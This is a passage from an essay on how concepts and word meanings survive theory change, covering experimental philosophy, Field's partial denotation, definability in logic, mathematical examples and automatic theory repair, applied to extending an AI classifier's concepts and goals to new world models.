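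Some people probably chose the two-senses statement because they were unsure. Between 15% and 25% chose it even when the thing shared neither appearance nor structure with the familiar kind. The wording probably matters too. In an earlier experiment by Jylkkä, Railo and Haukioja, which Devitt and Porter summarise, participants could answer "on the one hand yes, on the other hand no", and only 17% did. Tobia and colleagues also asked 182 people to rate the two halves of their statement separately, from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). For things with the familiar appearance, the averages were 4.73 for being a member in a sense and 4.39 for not truly being one, both slightly above the midpoint of 4.

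Context changed people's answers. Tobia and colleagues told some of another 456 participants that a university had to provide students with water for a science practical, and others that a town required approval for home pools of water. People were more willing to count the Twin Earth liquid as water under the town's rule. The same shift appeared with a more realistic case, a genetically modified fish that looks and tastes exactly like salmon, among both 150 online participants and 193 graduate students, mostly from Harvard, Princeton, Stanford and Yale, so carelessness probably doesn't explain it.

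Tobia and colleagues think that people have two sets of criteria for natural kinds, one for appearance and one for deep structure, and that context selects between them. They admit that a single set could also explain why people's judgments shift, if context changes how much each property counts. "Healthy" may work this way, since people sometimes care more about sugar and sometimes more about vitamins.

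Other experiments have produced conflicting results. *Are Natural Kind Terms Ambiguous?* (2023) asked 600 participants one of three types of question about similar cases. The results did not confirm that kind terms have two meanings, and were consistent with the view that deep structure is the only criterion for belonging to a kind. But the three experiments in *Reports from Twin Earth* (2019) found that appearance and underlying nature were both central. Two experiments in *Concept possession, experimental semantics, and hybrid theories of reference* found the same for descriptive and causal information. The question is still open, and the answer seems to depend heavily on how researchers ask it.

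Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon argue in *Ambiguous Reference* that a kind term sometimes refers to whatever its users were in contact with and sometimes to whatever fits their description, depending on the conversation. In a story Devitt and Porter adapted from theirs, medieval biologists describe the "catoblepas", a scaly, bull-like animal with poisonous breath and a head too heavy to lift. No such animal ever existed, but historians discover that the biologists had seen wildebeest and misdescribed them. Catoblepas are wildebeest if contact with samples fixes reference, but they never existed if the description fixes it.

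Devitt and Porter had hoped that people's use of the word in their own sentences would support the theory of Kripke and Putnam. They asked 80 people what textbooks should say about catoblepas. Of the 53 usable answers, 30 treated the animals as real and 23 did not, a split consistent with chance. When they asked people to judge ready-made statements instead, 34 of 38 participants agreed that catoblepas "were real animals that were falsely described", and 33 of 40 others agreed that catoblepas "did not really exist". Another 62 people judged both statements, and 31 contradicted themselves, nearly all by agreeing with both.

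Devitt and Porter think people contradict themselves in the experiment because it tests them on a word they have only just met and aren't yet competent with. That is a fair criticism of the experiment as evidence about "tiger" or "water", but it makes the result more relevant to concept extrapolation, where a system often has to extend a concept that it knows only from a few cases and a description. Familiar words also produced contradictions in a 1996 study by Braisby, Franks and Hampton, which Devitt and Porter report. It described Tibby, a supposed cat that turns out to be a robot under Martian control. A significant number of participants gave the same verdict on the claim that Tibby is a cat but not a mammal and the claim that Tibby is not a cat.

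Expertise also matters. In a 1994 study by the psychologist Barbara Malt, people estimated that tea is 91% H₂O and salt water only 83%, although they call only the salt water "water". *Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask* (Mazzuca, Arcovito and colleagues, 2025) compared Italian chemists with laypeople on similar tasks and found that the chemists gave chemical composition more weight. It also describes a study across ten countries in which more educated people were more likely to go by structure in the water case. The philosopher Martí cautions that such experiments collect people's initial reactions, and it is unclear what a theory of reference should do with these. They still matter to designers, who will mostly get initial reactions if they ask people to label new cases.

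### Clusters of laws

In 1962, before he wrote about Twin Earth, Putnam had proposed that laws hold a scientific concept together. His example was kinetic energy, which physicists used to define as half a body's mass times the square of its speed. In relativity it is

(1/√(1 − v²/c²) − 1) m₀c² = ½m₀v² + ⅜m₀v⁴/c² + …

At everyday speeds, only the first term on the right matters. At 0.6 of the speed of light, the old formula gives 0.18 m₀c² and the new one gives 0.25 m₀c², so the old formula misses more than a quarter of the kinetic energy.

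Putnam denied that a definition fixes what "kinetic energy" means. Otherwise Einstein, who revised the defining formula, would no longer have been talking about kinetic energy, which Putnam found absurd. Physicists had learned that their formula for kinetic energy was approximate. They could learn this because kinetic energy appears in many other laws. It equals the work needed to bring a body from rest to its speed, it can turn into heat, and it contributes to a total that never changes. Putnam called such a concept a "law-cluster concept". Physicists can give up any one of the laws, including the one they call the definition, as long as enough of the others survive.

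This fits kinetic energy very well, but Putnam gave no rule for how many laws are enough, or which count for more. A concept could lose one law per generation until none of the original laws remained. The laws can also split between two successors, as they did with "mass". Newton relied on momentum being mass times velocity and on mass being the same for every observer. In relativity, the first law holds for relativistic mass and the second for rest mass.

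### Partial denotation

Hartry Field argued in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973) that Newton's word "mass" did not refer to any one thing. According to the summary in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "mass" as Newtonians used it partially refers to both rest mass and relativistic mass. A Newtonian sentence containing the word is true if it is true on both readings, false if it is false on both, and otherwise neither.

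A body with a rest mass of 1 kilogram moving at 0.6c has a relativistic mass of 1/√(1 − 0.36) = 1/0.8 = 1.25 kilograms. According to relativity, its momentum is 0.75c and its kinetic energy is 0.25c², with mass in kilograms. For the sentence about collisions, suppose two such bodies, each moving at 0.6c, collide head-on and stick together without losing any heat. They form a lump at rest with a mass of 2.5 kilograms, whether "mass" means rest mass or relativistic mass.

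| Newtonian sentence | "Mass" as relativistic mass | "Mass" as rest mass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The body's momentum is its mass times its velocity. | 1.25 × 0.6c = 0.75c: true | 1 × 0.6c = 0.6c: false | neither |
| Every observer finds the same mass. | 1.25 kg as it flies past, 1 kg alongside it: false | 1 kg for both: true | neither |
| The collision leaves the total mass unchanged. | 2.5 kg before and after: true | 2 kg before, 2.5 kg after: false | neither |
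| The body has more mass than a half-kilogram brick at rest. | 1.25 > 0.5: true | 1 > 0.5: true | true |
| The body's kinetic energy is half its mass times its speed squared. | 0.225c²: false | 0.18c²: false | false |

Neither the sentence about momentum nor the one about observers is false by itself, but each reading makes one of them false, so joining them with "and" gives a sentence that is false on both readings. Field can therefore explain how Newton went wrong without picking out a single false belief. Newton treated two quantities as one, which made almost no difference at the speeds he knew about.

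In *Theory-Dependent Terms* (1996), David Papineau accepts that theoretical definitions are imprecise, because nothing seems to determine which of a theory's assumptions define a term and which merely describe its referent. But he argues that this imprecision doesn't normally make reference indeterminate. If he is right, "mass" is a special case, and most scientific terms kept a single referent through scientific revolutions.

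"Mass" may not be a clean example either. *Implicaciones filosóficas del abandono del concepto del “masa relativística”* (Vargas, 2009) describes how physicists have been replacing relativistic mass with rest mass. Field has a good reply to anyone who concludes from this that Newton meant rest mass all along. A body has a total energy whether or not physicists call a multiple of it "mass", and Newton's law of momentum still fits only that quantity. The more serious limitation is that Field's method needs a list of candidates, which we got from Einstein, so nobody in 1800 could have used the method to find out which of their sentences about mass were at risk.

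### Patchworks

The philosopher Mark Wilson thinks that even ordinary descriptive words rarely have a single meaning that covers all their uses. He describes the use of such a word as a patchwork, with a different way of applying the word in each patch. For example, engineers find out how hard a metal is by pressing a point into it and measuring the dent, while mineralogists check which of two stones scratches the other. Rubber recovers from a dent, so engineers measure how far the point sinks in while they are still pressing it. These tests roughly agree where they overlap, but they don't all measure a single property.

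Wilson also imagines an isolated community that has never seen an aeroplane. If its members first see one in flight, they call it a bird and feel sure that the word always covered such things. If they first find it on the ground in the forest with people living in it, they call it a house and deny that it is a bird. Their past use of "bird" is the same in both stories. Whether they extend the word to aeroplanes depends on which situation they meet first, and they don't notice that their past use left the question open.

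De Benedetto (2022), in *Frameworks, Models, and Case Studies*, groups Wilson's account with Waismann's open texture as models of indeterminate conceptual change. Wilson goes further than Waismann in one respect, because he finds looseness within established use and not only at its edge. His account explains very well why people find an extension natural, but it is weaker on whether they should accept it. It is also unclear why a patchwork is one concept and not several that share a word.

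### Later use and shared topics

The aeroplane story can also support a more surprising view, which Henry Jackman defends and calls temporal externalism. On this view, the way people use a word later helps determine what earlier speakers meant by it. If the community goes on to call aeroplanes birds, then "bird" already covered aeroplanes before anyone there had seen one. Later use can only settle what earlier use left open. This fits the way people often describe extending a word, as discovering what it had covered all along. For "mass", the recent preference for rest mass would favour the view that Newton meant rest mass after all.

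One worry is that later use depends on accidents. If the community had found the aeroplane on the ground, the same sentences spoken a year earlier would have meant something else. Later speakers can also be confused or manipulated, which is a worse problem when the system extending the concept can influence them. If a system persuaded everyone to call captioned gloomy faces happy, this view would imply that it had been right to produce them.

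Philosophers who work on conceptual engineering, the deliberate revision of concepts, face the related objection that changing a word's meaning changes the subject. Herman Cappelen replies that a topic is less specific than an exact meaning, so it can stay the same when the meaning changes. When a parliament opens marriage to same-sex couples, the word applies to more couples than before, but supporters and opponents are still arguing about marriage. Sally Haslanger looks instead to the purpose a concept serves. Doctors use the concept of death to decide when to stop treatment, and relatives use it to know when to mourn. A brain-based definition took over these functions once ventilators could keep a heart beating after the brain had died.

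Purpose is useful here because it can guide the choice of an extension in advance. But people disagree about purposes, as they did in the argument over marriage, and one concept can have several purposes that support different extensions. Cappelen doubts that words have purposes in any helpful sense, since the only obvious purpose of "salmon" is to talk about salmon. His own account relies on people's judgements about whether they are still on the same topic. A machine could learn those judgements for familiar cases, but people can't make them for unfamiliar cases until they have something to discuss.

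### Temperature and the four elements

Temperature is a good test because it has two successors, the physicist's quantity and felt warmth, which can differ. A steel spoon and a wooden spoon left in the same drawer overnight have the same physical temperature, but the steel one feels colder because it draws heat from the hand faster.

Kuhn would have to count both successors, physical temperature and felt warmth, as new concepts. That is hard to accept, because thermometers stayed useful while physicists changed their minds about what heat was. Kripke argued that "heat" refers to the motion of molecules and that the sensation just helped us find it, so only physical temperature continues the old concept. Anyone who calls the steel spoon colder is then mistaken, which is sensible in a laboratory but of little help to someone judging how a bath will feel. On Putnam's account, the old concept's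 cluster of laws splits between the two successors. Physical temperature keeps the laws about gases and heat flow, and felt warmth keeps the ones about shivering and comfort.

Field's method gives the most precise result. It counts "the steel spoon is colder than the wooden one" as neither true nor false, because the sentence is true of felt warmth and false of physical temperature, while "boiling water is hotter than ice" is true on both readings. Wilson would expect usage to divide this way between the laboratory and the bathroom. On Haslanger's approach, the choice of reading depends on what the concept is needed for, since an oven needs the physical quantity but living-room heating is there for people's comfort. A temporal externalist would interpret earlier speakers in light of later usage, which reserved "temperature" for the physical quantity and "warm" for the sensation.

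Earth, water, air and fire are harder, because no modern concept clearly continues them. In Aristotle's theory, each element combines two qualities. Fire is hot and dry, air hot and wet, water cold and wet, and earth cold and dry. One element turns into another when a quality changes. Almost none of these laws survived, so no cluster of them remains to identify a modern successor. Samples don't help much either, because although the samples people called water are mostly H₂O, air is a mixture of gases, fire is a chemical reaction, and no hidden structure makes all four of them elements. Kuhn's account handles this case well, since it allows a historian to understand the concept without finding a modern equivalent.

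On Field's account, "element" could partially denote both states of matter and chemical elements. "There are four elements" would then be true if it is read as being about solid, liquid, gas and plasma, but false if it is read as being about the chemical elements, since there are more than one hundred. But the match with states of matter looks like a coincidence, and it is at least as plausible that the old word denoted nothing. In Wilson's terms, "fire" and "air" kept their everyday patches and lost the theoretical one. Temporal externalists can say that chemists settled the matter in favour of the chemical elements by keeping the word "element".

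We can also use a concept's purpose to identify its successor. If the point of Aristotle's elements was to name what everything consists of, their successors are the chemical elements, and a chemist can say that Aristotle was wrong about how many there are. Physicists could argue that the successors are quarks and electrons instead. Purpose matters even more when the old concept is part of a goal. Ancient doctors tried to keep the hot, the cold, the wet and the dry in balance in their patients. No modern doctor could carry out that instruction as written, but they could ask what the balance was for and look after the patient's health.

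### A concept that comes only with examples

Scientists who changed their theories had laws, instruments and colleagues to argue with, as well as examples. A classifier trained only on smiling faces marked "happy" and frowning faces marked "sad" has just the examples, and the accounts differ on what "happy" means when the classifier is given a frowning face marked "happy".

If meaning comes from theory, as Kuhn and Feyerabend held, a learned system's concepts can come only from the theory it forms for itself. Two systems trained on the same pictures could then have different concepts from the start, and neither would necessarily share the designers' concepts. If samples fix a word's reference, the word applies to whatever shares the underlying nature of the training pictures. Those pictures share both a smile and a caption, so the qua problem arises again, because the samples don't determine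 which of the two the word refers to. A preference for deep structure would help only if one of these features explained the other, as the structure of H₂O explains why water dissolves sugar.

A law-cluster concept needs laws, but the pictures contain only one regularity, that smiles go with "happy", and the gloomy face breaks it. The designers could supply more laws, such as that happy people tend to laugh or that painting over a caption does not make anyone happier. Haslanger's approach also needs information from outside the examples, namely the classifier's purpose.

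On Field's account, "happy" partially denotes both features, the smile and the caption. Calling a gloomy face captioned "happy" happy is therefore neither true nor false, while calling a smiling face with the same caption happy is true. This suggests a cautious rule of acting only on cases where every reading gives the same answer. The rule works if the list of readings is complete, but the system would have to draw up that list without a later theory to supply it, as Einstein's did for "mass".

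Wilson's account leads to a testable prediction. Two copies of the same classifier, trained further on the same new pictures but in a different order, might extend "happy" differently, just as the way the islanders extended their word depended on where they first saw the aeroplane. For a temporal externalist, what the first "happy" labels meant is not yet fully settled, because it depends partly on how people later label faces like those in the new pictures.

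## What can formal logic say about a term when its theory is extended or replaced?

Historians can disagree about what Newton meant by "mass" partly because he never listed everything his theory assumed. Logicians study terms in axiomatic theories, whose assumptions are all listed. An axiomatic theory consists of a vocabulary, some sentences in that vocabulary called axioms, and every sentence that follows from the axioms. We say that the theory proves these sentences. Because the assumptions are written down, we can treat whether they determine what a term applies to as a mathematical question.

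In logic, a model of a theory is a collection of objects, with an interpretation of each term in the theory's vocabulary, that makes all the axioms true. A world model is closer to what logicians call a theory. The same theory can have many models, just as many families can fit the same description.

An explicit definition of a term gives a condition, stated in other terms, that holds of exactly the things the term applies to:

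x is the mother of y ↔ x is female and x is a parent of y.

A theory implicitly defines a term if any two models of the theory that have the same objects and agree on the interpretation of every other term also agree on the interpretation of this one.

Alessandro Padoa turned this into a test. A term can't be defined from certain others if two models agree on the others but disagree on the term. Bennett, in *Building Up*, applies the test to family relationships. Suppose Ann is Ben's mother and Cleo is not a blood relative of either. In one model Ben and Cleo are married, and in the other they aren't. Each person's sex and parents are the same in both models, but Ann is Cleo's mother-in-law only in the first. So sex and parenthood alone are not enough to define "mother-in-law".

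In 1953 the Dutch logician Evert Beth proved that the test identifies every definable term in a first-order theory, where "every" and "some" range over objects and not over properties of objects. If all models of the theory that agree on everything else also agree on the term, the theory proves an explicit definition of it. *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy* (2026) describes this result as the equivalence of implicit and explicit definability.

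This is encouraging when a system describes the world in quantum fields but is supposed to protect human beings. If one first-order theory covers both vocabularies, and the fields determine who is human in every model of that theory, then some formula about fields defines "human being". Bennett argues that a complete description of the material states of the universe would determine every case of someone being afraid of dogs, which suggests that even notions like this are definable in basic terms. But he expects most everyday laws would be too intricate to use if rewritten in those terms.

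The theorem's condition is hard to meet. The fields have to determine what the term refers to in every model of the theory, not just in the actual world, and they do so only if someone has already written enough axioms connecting fields to people. A definition also inherits any gaps in the terms it uses. When three women share the roles of a mother, defining "mother" as "female parent" doesn't settle which of them is the mother, because "parent" has the same gap.

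### How a term can lose its definition

The captioned faces make a small theory. Suppose every face has one of the two captions, and take three axioms:

1. Every smiling face marked "happy" is happy.
2. No unsmiling face marked "sad" is happy.
3. A face is marked "happy" if and only if it is smiling.

These axioms implicitly define "happy", because axiom 3 excludes the mixed cases that the other two leave open. Beth's theorem guarantees an explicit definition, and this theory has several. For example, it proves that a face is happy if and only if it is smiling, and also that a face is happy if and only if it is marked "happy".

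If we drop axiom 3 to allow a gloomy face marked "happy", the remaining axioms have one model in which this face is happy and another, with the same smiles and captions, in which it isn't. By Padoa's test, "happy" can then no longer be defined in terms of smile and caption. The axioms about happiness are unchanged, but the dropped axiom, which was about faces and captions, had made the different definitions equivalent. This is an example of model splintering that is simple enough to prove things about.

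If a term has lost its definition, we could add a new one. The standard check in logic is whether such an addition gives a conservative extension of the old theory. A theory with a larger vocabulary is a conservative extension if it proves everything the old theory proves, and nothing new that we can state in the old vocabulary. Adding an explicit definition of a new word is always conservative, since we could replace the word with its definition wherever it occurs.

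If a theory of smiles and captions has neither axiom 3 nor the word "happy", adding "a face is happy if and only if it is smiling" is conservative. So is adding "a face is happy if and only if it is marked 'happy'". Both definitions agree with axioms 1 and 2, so they fit all the training labels. But adding both is not conservative, because together they imply that smiles and captions always match, which is a claim about pictures that the old theory doesn't prove. Checking for conservativeness can ensure that a new definition adds no factual claims, but it can't determine which definition to add.

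### Prime numbers

Mathematicians have faced the same choice with concepts much more precise than happiness. A whole number greater than 1 is prime if its only divisors among the whole numbers are 1 and itself, so 5 is prime. The Gaussian integers are the numbers a + bi, where a and b are ordinary integers and i² = −1. They include the ordinary integers, as the cases where b is zero. But in this larger system

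5 = (2 + i)(2 − i),

so 5 is no longer prime. (Factors of 1, −1, i and −i don't count, because they divide everything.)

The number 3 stays prime in the Gaussian integers. The norm of a + bi is a² + b², and the norm of a product is the product of the norms. Since 3 has norm 9, it could only split into two factors of norm 3, but no two integer squares add up to 3. The norm of 5 is 25, and 5 = 2² + 1², so 5 factors as (2 + i)(2 − i).

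The number 5 is prime in the ordinary integers but not in the Gaussian integers (numbers a + bi, where a and b are ordinary integers), because the definition of "prime" refers to all possible divisors and the Gaussian integers include more of them. Logicians can describe the relation between the two systems exactly, using an interpretation. An interpretation of a theory T in a theory S translates each basic term of T into a formula of S and limits "every" and "some" to a suitable range of objects, so that every theorem of T becomes a theorem of S. To interpret the theory of ordinary integers in the theory of Gaussian integers, we limit the range to numbers with b = 0. The old statement that 5 is prime then becomes a statement about ordinary integer factors, and it is still true.

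There is also an interpretation in the other direction. We can treat a + bi as the pair (a, b) of ordinary integers, with multiplication given by

(a, b)(c, d) = (ac − bd, ad + bc).

This translation would turn any contradiction in the theory of Gaussian integers into a contradiction about ordinary integers, so the theory of Gaussian integers is consistent if the theory of ordinary integers is.

Number theorists keep both concepts, calling them rational primes and Gaussian primes, but a system with a goal may have to choose one to act on. If it carries the wording of a definition over to a new theory, the same wording can lead it to classify a familiar case the opposite way.

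"Prime" can also split into two concepts. An ordinary whole number p greater than 1 is prime exactly when p divides a or b whenever it divides their product ab. The number 6 is not prime, for example, because it divides 4 × 9 but neither 4 nor 9. Either this property or the one taught in school could therefore define "prime" for these numbers.

Now consider the numbers a + b√−5, where a and b are again ordinary integers. In this system

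6 = 2 · 3 = (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5).

The norm is now a² + 5b², which gives 4 for 2, 9 for 3, and 6 for both 1 + √−5 and 1 − √−5. Splitting any of these four numbers further would require a factor with norm 2 or 3, and a² + 5b² never takes those values. So 2 passes the school test, but it fails the test about products because it divides (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5) without dividing either factor.

Although 2 meets the familiar school definition of a prime in this system, mathematicians call it "irreducible" and reserve "prime" for numbers that pass the test about products. That property makes factorisation into primes unique in the ordinary integers, whereas factorisation into irreducible numbers need not be unique, as the example of 6 shows. In the nineteenth century Ernst Kummer and Richard Dedekind recovered unique factorisation by factoring certain sets of numbers, which Dedekind called ideals. The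 ideal belonging to 2 factors as P·P and the one belonging to 3 as Q·R, while those of the other two factors are P·Q and P·R. Both factorisations of 6 are therefore regroupings of P·P·Q·R. The test about products carries over to ideals, and mathematicians gave the name "prime" to the property that preserved unique factorisation.

### The factorial

The factorial of a positive whole number n, written n!, is the product 1 · 2 · … · n, so 4! is 24. The equations 1! = 1 and (n + 1)! = (n + 1) · n! determine the factorial of every positive whole number, but they don't determine a factorial for ¼.

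Suppose we look for a function f on the positive real numbers with f(1) = 1 and f(x + 1) = (x + 1) · f(x). The standard choice comes from the gamma function:

f(x) = ∫₀^∞ tˣ e⁻ᵗ dt,

which gives f(¼) ≈ 0.906. But here is a rival:

g(x) = f(x) · (1 + ½ sin 2πx).

The sine is zero at every whole number, so g gives all the ordinary factorials. The sine also repeats each time x increases by one, so g obeys the same rule as f. But g(¼) is about 1.36. Replacing the ½ with other numbers between −1 and 1 gives infinitely many more alternatives, all smooth and positive.

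In 1922 Harald Bohr and Johannes Mollerup showed that only the standard choice remains if we also require log-convexity. This means that the graph of log f never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. The slopes of such a graph can't decrease as we move to the right. Between n and n + x, where n is at least 2 and x lies between 0 and 1, the average slope of log f must therefore lie between its average slopes over the whole steps on either side. Those are log n and log(n + 1), which gives

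nˣ · n! ≤ f(n + x) ≤ (n + 1)ˣ · n!

Applying the rule for f repeatedly shows that f(n + x) = (x + 1)(x + 2)…(x + n) · f(x). Dividing the limits on f(n + x) by this product gives limits on f(x). For x = ¼ and n = 2, the limits are about 0.846 and 0.936, which already excludes the rival's value of 1.36. At n = 100 they differ by a quarter of one per cent, and as n grows they converge to a single value.

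The ordinary factorials suggest log-convexity, since their logarithms rise in increasing steps of log 2, log 3, log 4 and so on. But they don't require the pattern to hold between whole numbers, and someone with other priorities might not ask for it. In 1894 Jacques Hadamard constructed a function that matches the factorials at whole numbers and is finite for every real number, unlike the gamma function, which goes to infinity at some negative numbers. But his function breaks the rule f(x + 1) = (x + 1) · f(x) between whole numbers.

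Anything that follows from the old theory holds in every extension of it, so it can't rule any of them out. If the old theory leaves several extensions open, only a requirement that doesn't follow from it can narrow them to one.

### Stretched concepts

The philosopher Imre Lakatos studied how mathematicians choose such requirements. His main example, in a dialogue published in the 1960s, was Euler's formula for polyhedra (solids with flat faces), V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a square picture frame gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0, and a cube with a cubical hollow inside gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.

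Some characters in the dialogue deny that these things are polyhedra and rewrite the definition to exclude them, which Lakatos called monster-barring. Others accept the counterexamples and restrict the theorem to a class of solids where it seems safe. Lakatos preferred to go back to the proof, which removes one face and stretches the rest flat, as if the solid were made of rubber. A picture frame can't be stretched flat this way, so the proof shows which condition the theorem needs.

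Lakatos thought that whoever first called the picture frame a polyhedron had stretched the concept, and that mathematics often advances through such stretching. Later mathematicians supported his view when they replaced the 2 in Euler's formula, V − E + F = 2, with 2 − 2h for a surface with h tunnels through it. The new formula also covers the frame, which has one tunnel.

This is a good way to choose an extension when a concept's purpose is to prove theorems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that mathematicians want definitions to be fruitful, while a chemist wants accuracy and a supreme court wants fairness. "Death" and "happiness" seem closer to the court's case, and a failed proof won't reveal what their definitions lack.

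### Whether axioms fix what words refer to

In all these examples, one term was in question while the rest of the vocabulary kept its meaning. We can't assume this when a new theory replaces an old one entirely. In the late 1970s, Putnam argued that axioms alone never fix what any of their terms refer to.

Take any model of a theory and rearrange its objects, so that a function h sends each object to an object and every object is used exactly once. Then change the interpretation to match. A name that referred to a now refers to h(a), and a predicate that applied to the members of a set P now applies to their images, h(P). Since

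a is in P if and only if h(a) is in h(P),

every simple sentence stays true or stays false. The same holds for relations between objects, and so for every longer sentence built out of these. If h swaps cats with cherries, "cat" now refers to cherries, and all the theory's sentences about cats are exactly as true as before.

Adding axioms doesn't help, because the argument works for any set of sentences. Beth's theorem doesn't help either, because it shows when the other terms settle a given term, and here all the terms change together. Newton's "mass" was less troublesome in this respect, since its two readings made different sentences true. Putnam also used the older Löwenheim–Skolem theorem. If a first-order theory with a countable vocabulary has an infinite model, it has models of every infinite size, so its axioms can't even settle how many things there are.

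The natural reply is that "cat" refers to cats because cats, not cherries, cause people to use the word. Putnam answered that this was "just more theory", because it adds sentences containing words like "cause", which we can reinterpret too. Lewis objected that this misunderstands the reply, which requires that the word actually be connected to cats in the right way, not just that some sentence about causes be true. He made the same point about his own appeal to natural properties.

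Lewis seems to be right about this, but he concedes in his reply that something other than the sentences has to determine what they are about, and a designer who gives a system only a list of axioms hasn't supplied it. An image classifier is causally connected to the faces in its photographs, but also to the captions.

### Formal models of conceptual revision

Some philosophers have tried to describe step by step how concepts are replaced. In 1992 Paul Thagard represented a scientific theory as a network of concepts and objects with four types of link: one concept is a kind of another, one is part of another, a general rule connects two concepts, or an object is an instance of a concept. He ranked changes to such a network by how radical they are. The mildest is adding an instance, such as the information that a blob on the horizon is a whale. Adding new concepts is more radical, and moving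 a whole branch is more radical still, as when Darwin placed humans among the animals. The most radical is changing the principle of classification, as Darwin did when he classified by ancestry instead of form.

Thagard claimed that existing logics of belief revision could handle only new instances and new rules. In *Taking Up Thagard’s Challenge*, Bozdag and De Benedetto (2022) responded with a logic that revises the network of concepts. They require the "kind of" links to form a tree, with one concept at the top and a single path to it from every other concept. To revise a network, they add the new information and any links it implies. If the result is not such a tree, they look for its largest parts that form one and contain the new information. Another operation, contraction, removes links and then restores the tree.

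In their example, humans and whales are kinds of mammal and orcas are a kind of whale. The new information is that Bob is an orca and that orcas are a kind of fish. The combined network has two concepts at the top, fish and mammal, and two paths upward from "orca". The method allows only one top concept and gives priority to new information, so the revised network keeps orcas as fish. It also drops the links that made humans and whales mammals, although nothing in the new information contradicted them. The method keeps the concepts in order but doesn't ensure that the resulting classifications are true. Bozdag and De Benedetto compare the dropped links to the knowledge that real scientific revolutions sometimes lose, and note that allowing several separate trees would avoid this loss.

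When several revised networks are possible, the method needs a ranking of them, which must again come from outside the logic. Bozdag and De Benedetto don't specify one, but suggest that it could reflect evidence, simplicity or fidelity to the core of the old theory. Their logic reproduces all of Thagard's types of conceptual change except a change of classifying principle. Like Putnam's rearrangements, that change concerns how to interpret the links and may leave the network itself unchanged.

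De Benedetto tried the method on the work of the chemist Antoine Lavoisier. By 1774 Lavoisier thought that burning sulphur and phosphorus absorb common air, and that calxes, the powders left when metals are strongly heated, contain it. By 1777 he thought that only one part of common air, "pure air", was involved. De Benedetto removes the three links to common air, adds pure air as one of its parts, and adds three links to pure air. This produces the network that Thagard had drawn for 1777. To get from 1777 to 1789, De Benedetto treats "oxygen" as a new label for "pure air". That is a reasonable reading of the history, but Kuhn and his critics disagreed about whether the old concept survived, and here the modeller decides that before the calculation starts.

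Peter Gärdenfors and Frank Zenker use geometry instead. In a conceptual space, each dimension is a quality such as brightness or weight, and a concept is a region. As De Benedetto describes it, they rank five types of change. The mildest is adding or deleting a special law, such as the law for springs in Newtonian mechanics. The next two are changing a scale, as from Celsius to Kelvin, and changing how much a dimension matters, as when eighteenth-century chemists paid less attention to colour. Joining or separating dimensions is more radical, as when Einstein combined space and time. The most radical is adding or deleting a dimension, as when physicists gave up the ether.

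This fits the captioned faces well, because a system that learns to tell smiles from captions has separated two dimensions it used to treat as one. But the ranking measures how much a theory has changed, and even a small change can leave a concept with two readings. The analysis also requires someone to supply the dimensions first.

### Automatic repair

Computer scientists have written programs that automatically change a theory's vocabulary. In *Towards Ontology Evolution in Physics*, Bundy and Chan (2008) described one called GALILEO, designed to find and remove contradictions between a theory and an experiment. They use "ontology" to mean any logical theory, including its vocabulary.

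Bundy defines repair as follows. Suppose a theory proves a sentence that is false in the real world. A change to the theory is a repair if the new theory no longer proves the new version of that sentence, or if the new version is true. By this definition, deleting every axiom would also be a repair. To exclude such drastic measures, Bundy and Chan adapted the idea of a conservative extension to changes of vocabulary. If ν(O) is the repaired form of a theory O, and ν(φ) is the translation of an old sentence φ, they want

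ν(O) proves ν(φ) if and only if O proves φ.

The theory and the record of observations should each satisfy this separately. Only their combination changes, because it no longer leads to a contradiction.

The first example is the discovery of latent heat. In the eighteenth century, people used one concept for both heat and temperature. According to the theory of the time, water loses heat as it freezes. But a thermometer gives the same reading throughout. If a single function, Heat, represents both, the theory implies that its values at the start and end of freezing differ, while the observations imply that they are equal.

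GALILEO has a repair plan for such conflicts called "Where's my stuff?". It assumes that the theory and the observations concern different amounts of something, part of which is invisible to one of them. In the observations, it replaces Heat with a new function, Temp. In the theory, it keeps Heat and adds a definition:

LHF = Heat − Temp,

where LHF is short for the latent heat of fusion. The observations now prove only that Temp stays the same, while the theory still proves that Heat falls, so the contradiction is gone.

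The repair is not yet good physics, because it subtracts a temperature from an amount of energy and makes latent heat vary over time. Bundy and Chan say that later repairs would have to correct both errors. The program took the important step of splitting a function in two, but Bundy and Chan chose the names Temp and LHF with the intended meanings in mind, and knowledge of the eventual solution guided the interpretation of the parts.

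A repair can remove a contradiction and still be wrong. Bundy and Chan also applied the plan to an anomaly in Mercury's orbit, where the repair adds an unseen planet, Vulcan, to the theory. Nineteenth-century astronomers proposed the same planet, but it does not exist, and general relativity later explained the orbit without it.

Another anomaly has two possible repairs. Newtonian mechanics predicts that stars far from the centre of a spiral galaxy should orbit more slowly than those near it, but astronomers find that they move at roughly the same speed. The plan "Where's my stuff?" divides the galaxy's matter into a visible part and an invisible part, which is dark matter. A second plan, "Inconstancy", makes a supposed constant depend on something else. Here it lets the strength of gravity increase at accelerations far below 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared, which gives the rival theory,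 modified Newtonian dynamics. Each repair removes the contradiction, so astronomers have had to look for further evidence to choose between them.

A later project summary from UKRI, the British research funder, reports tests of three repair plans and describes the results as evidence for the approach. The tests used famous episodes whose outcomes the researchers already knew, so they are better evidence that the plans can express historical discoveries than that the program could make new ones. GALILEO also needed a person to prepare its input. The theory and the observations had to be explicit sentences in a shared vocabulary, and the 2008 version required the conflicting sentences to be in "just the right format". A classifier trained on captioned faces has weights and activations instead of such sentences, and researchers would first have to find out whether these contain anything that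 could serve as a vocabulary.

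## How can a goal be translated from an old world model to a new one?

Repairing a theory doesn't restate the goals that people had expressed in it. When GALILEO repaired the theory of freezing, it split one quantity, Heat, into heat and temperature. An agent whose goal was to keep Heat constant would then have to choose which of the two to keep constant whenever water froze.

De Blanc proposed a way to calculate how a goal should be restated in a new model. One of his examples is an agent that knows classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its model defines through the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model that doesn't mention atoms, it can no longer work out which states meet the goal. De Blanc wanted programmers to choose one model they understand and write a utility function for it, which gives each state a number for how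 good it is. Before anyone turned the agent on, a program would translate this function into all the other models the agent might come to believe.

### Matching the states of two models

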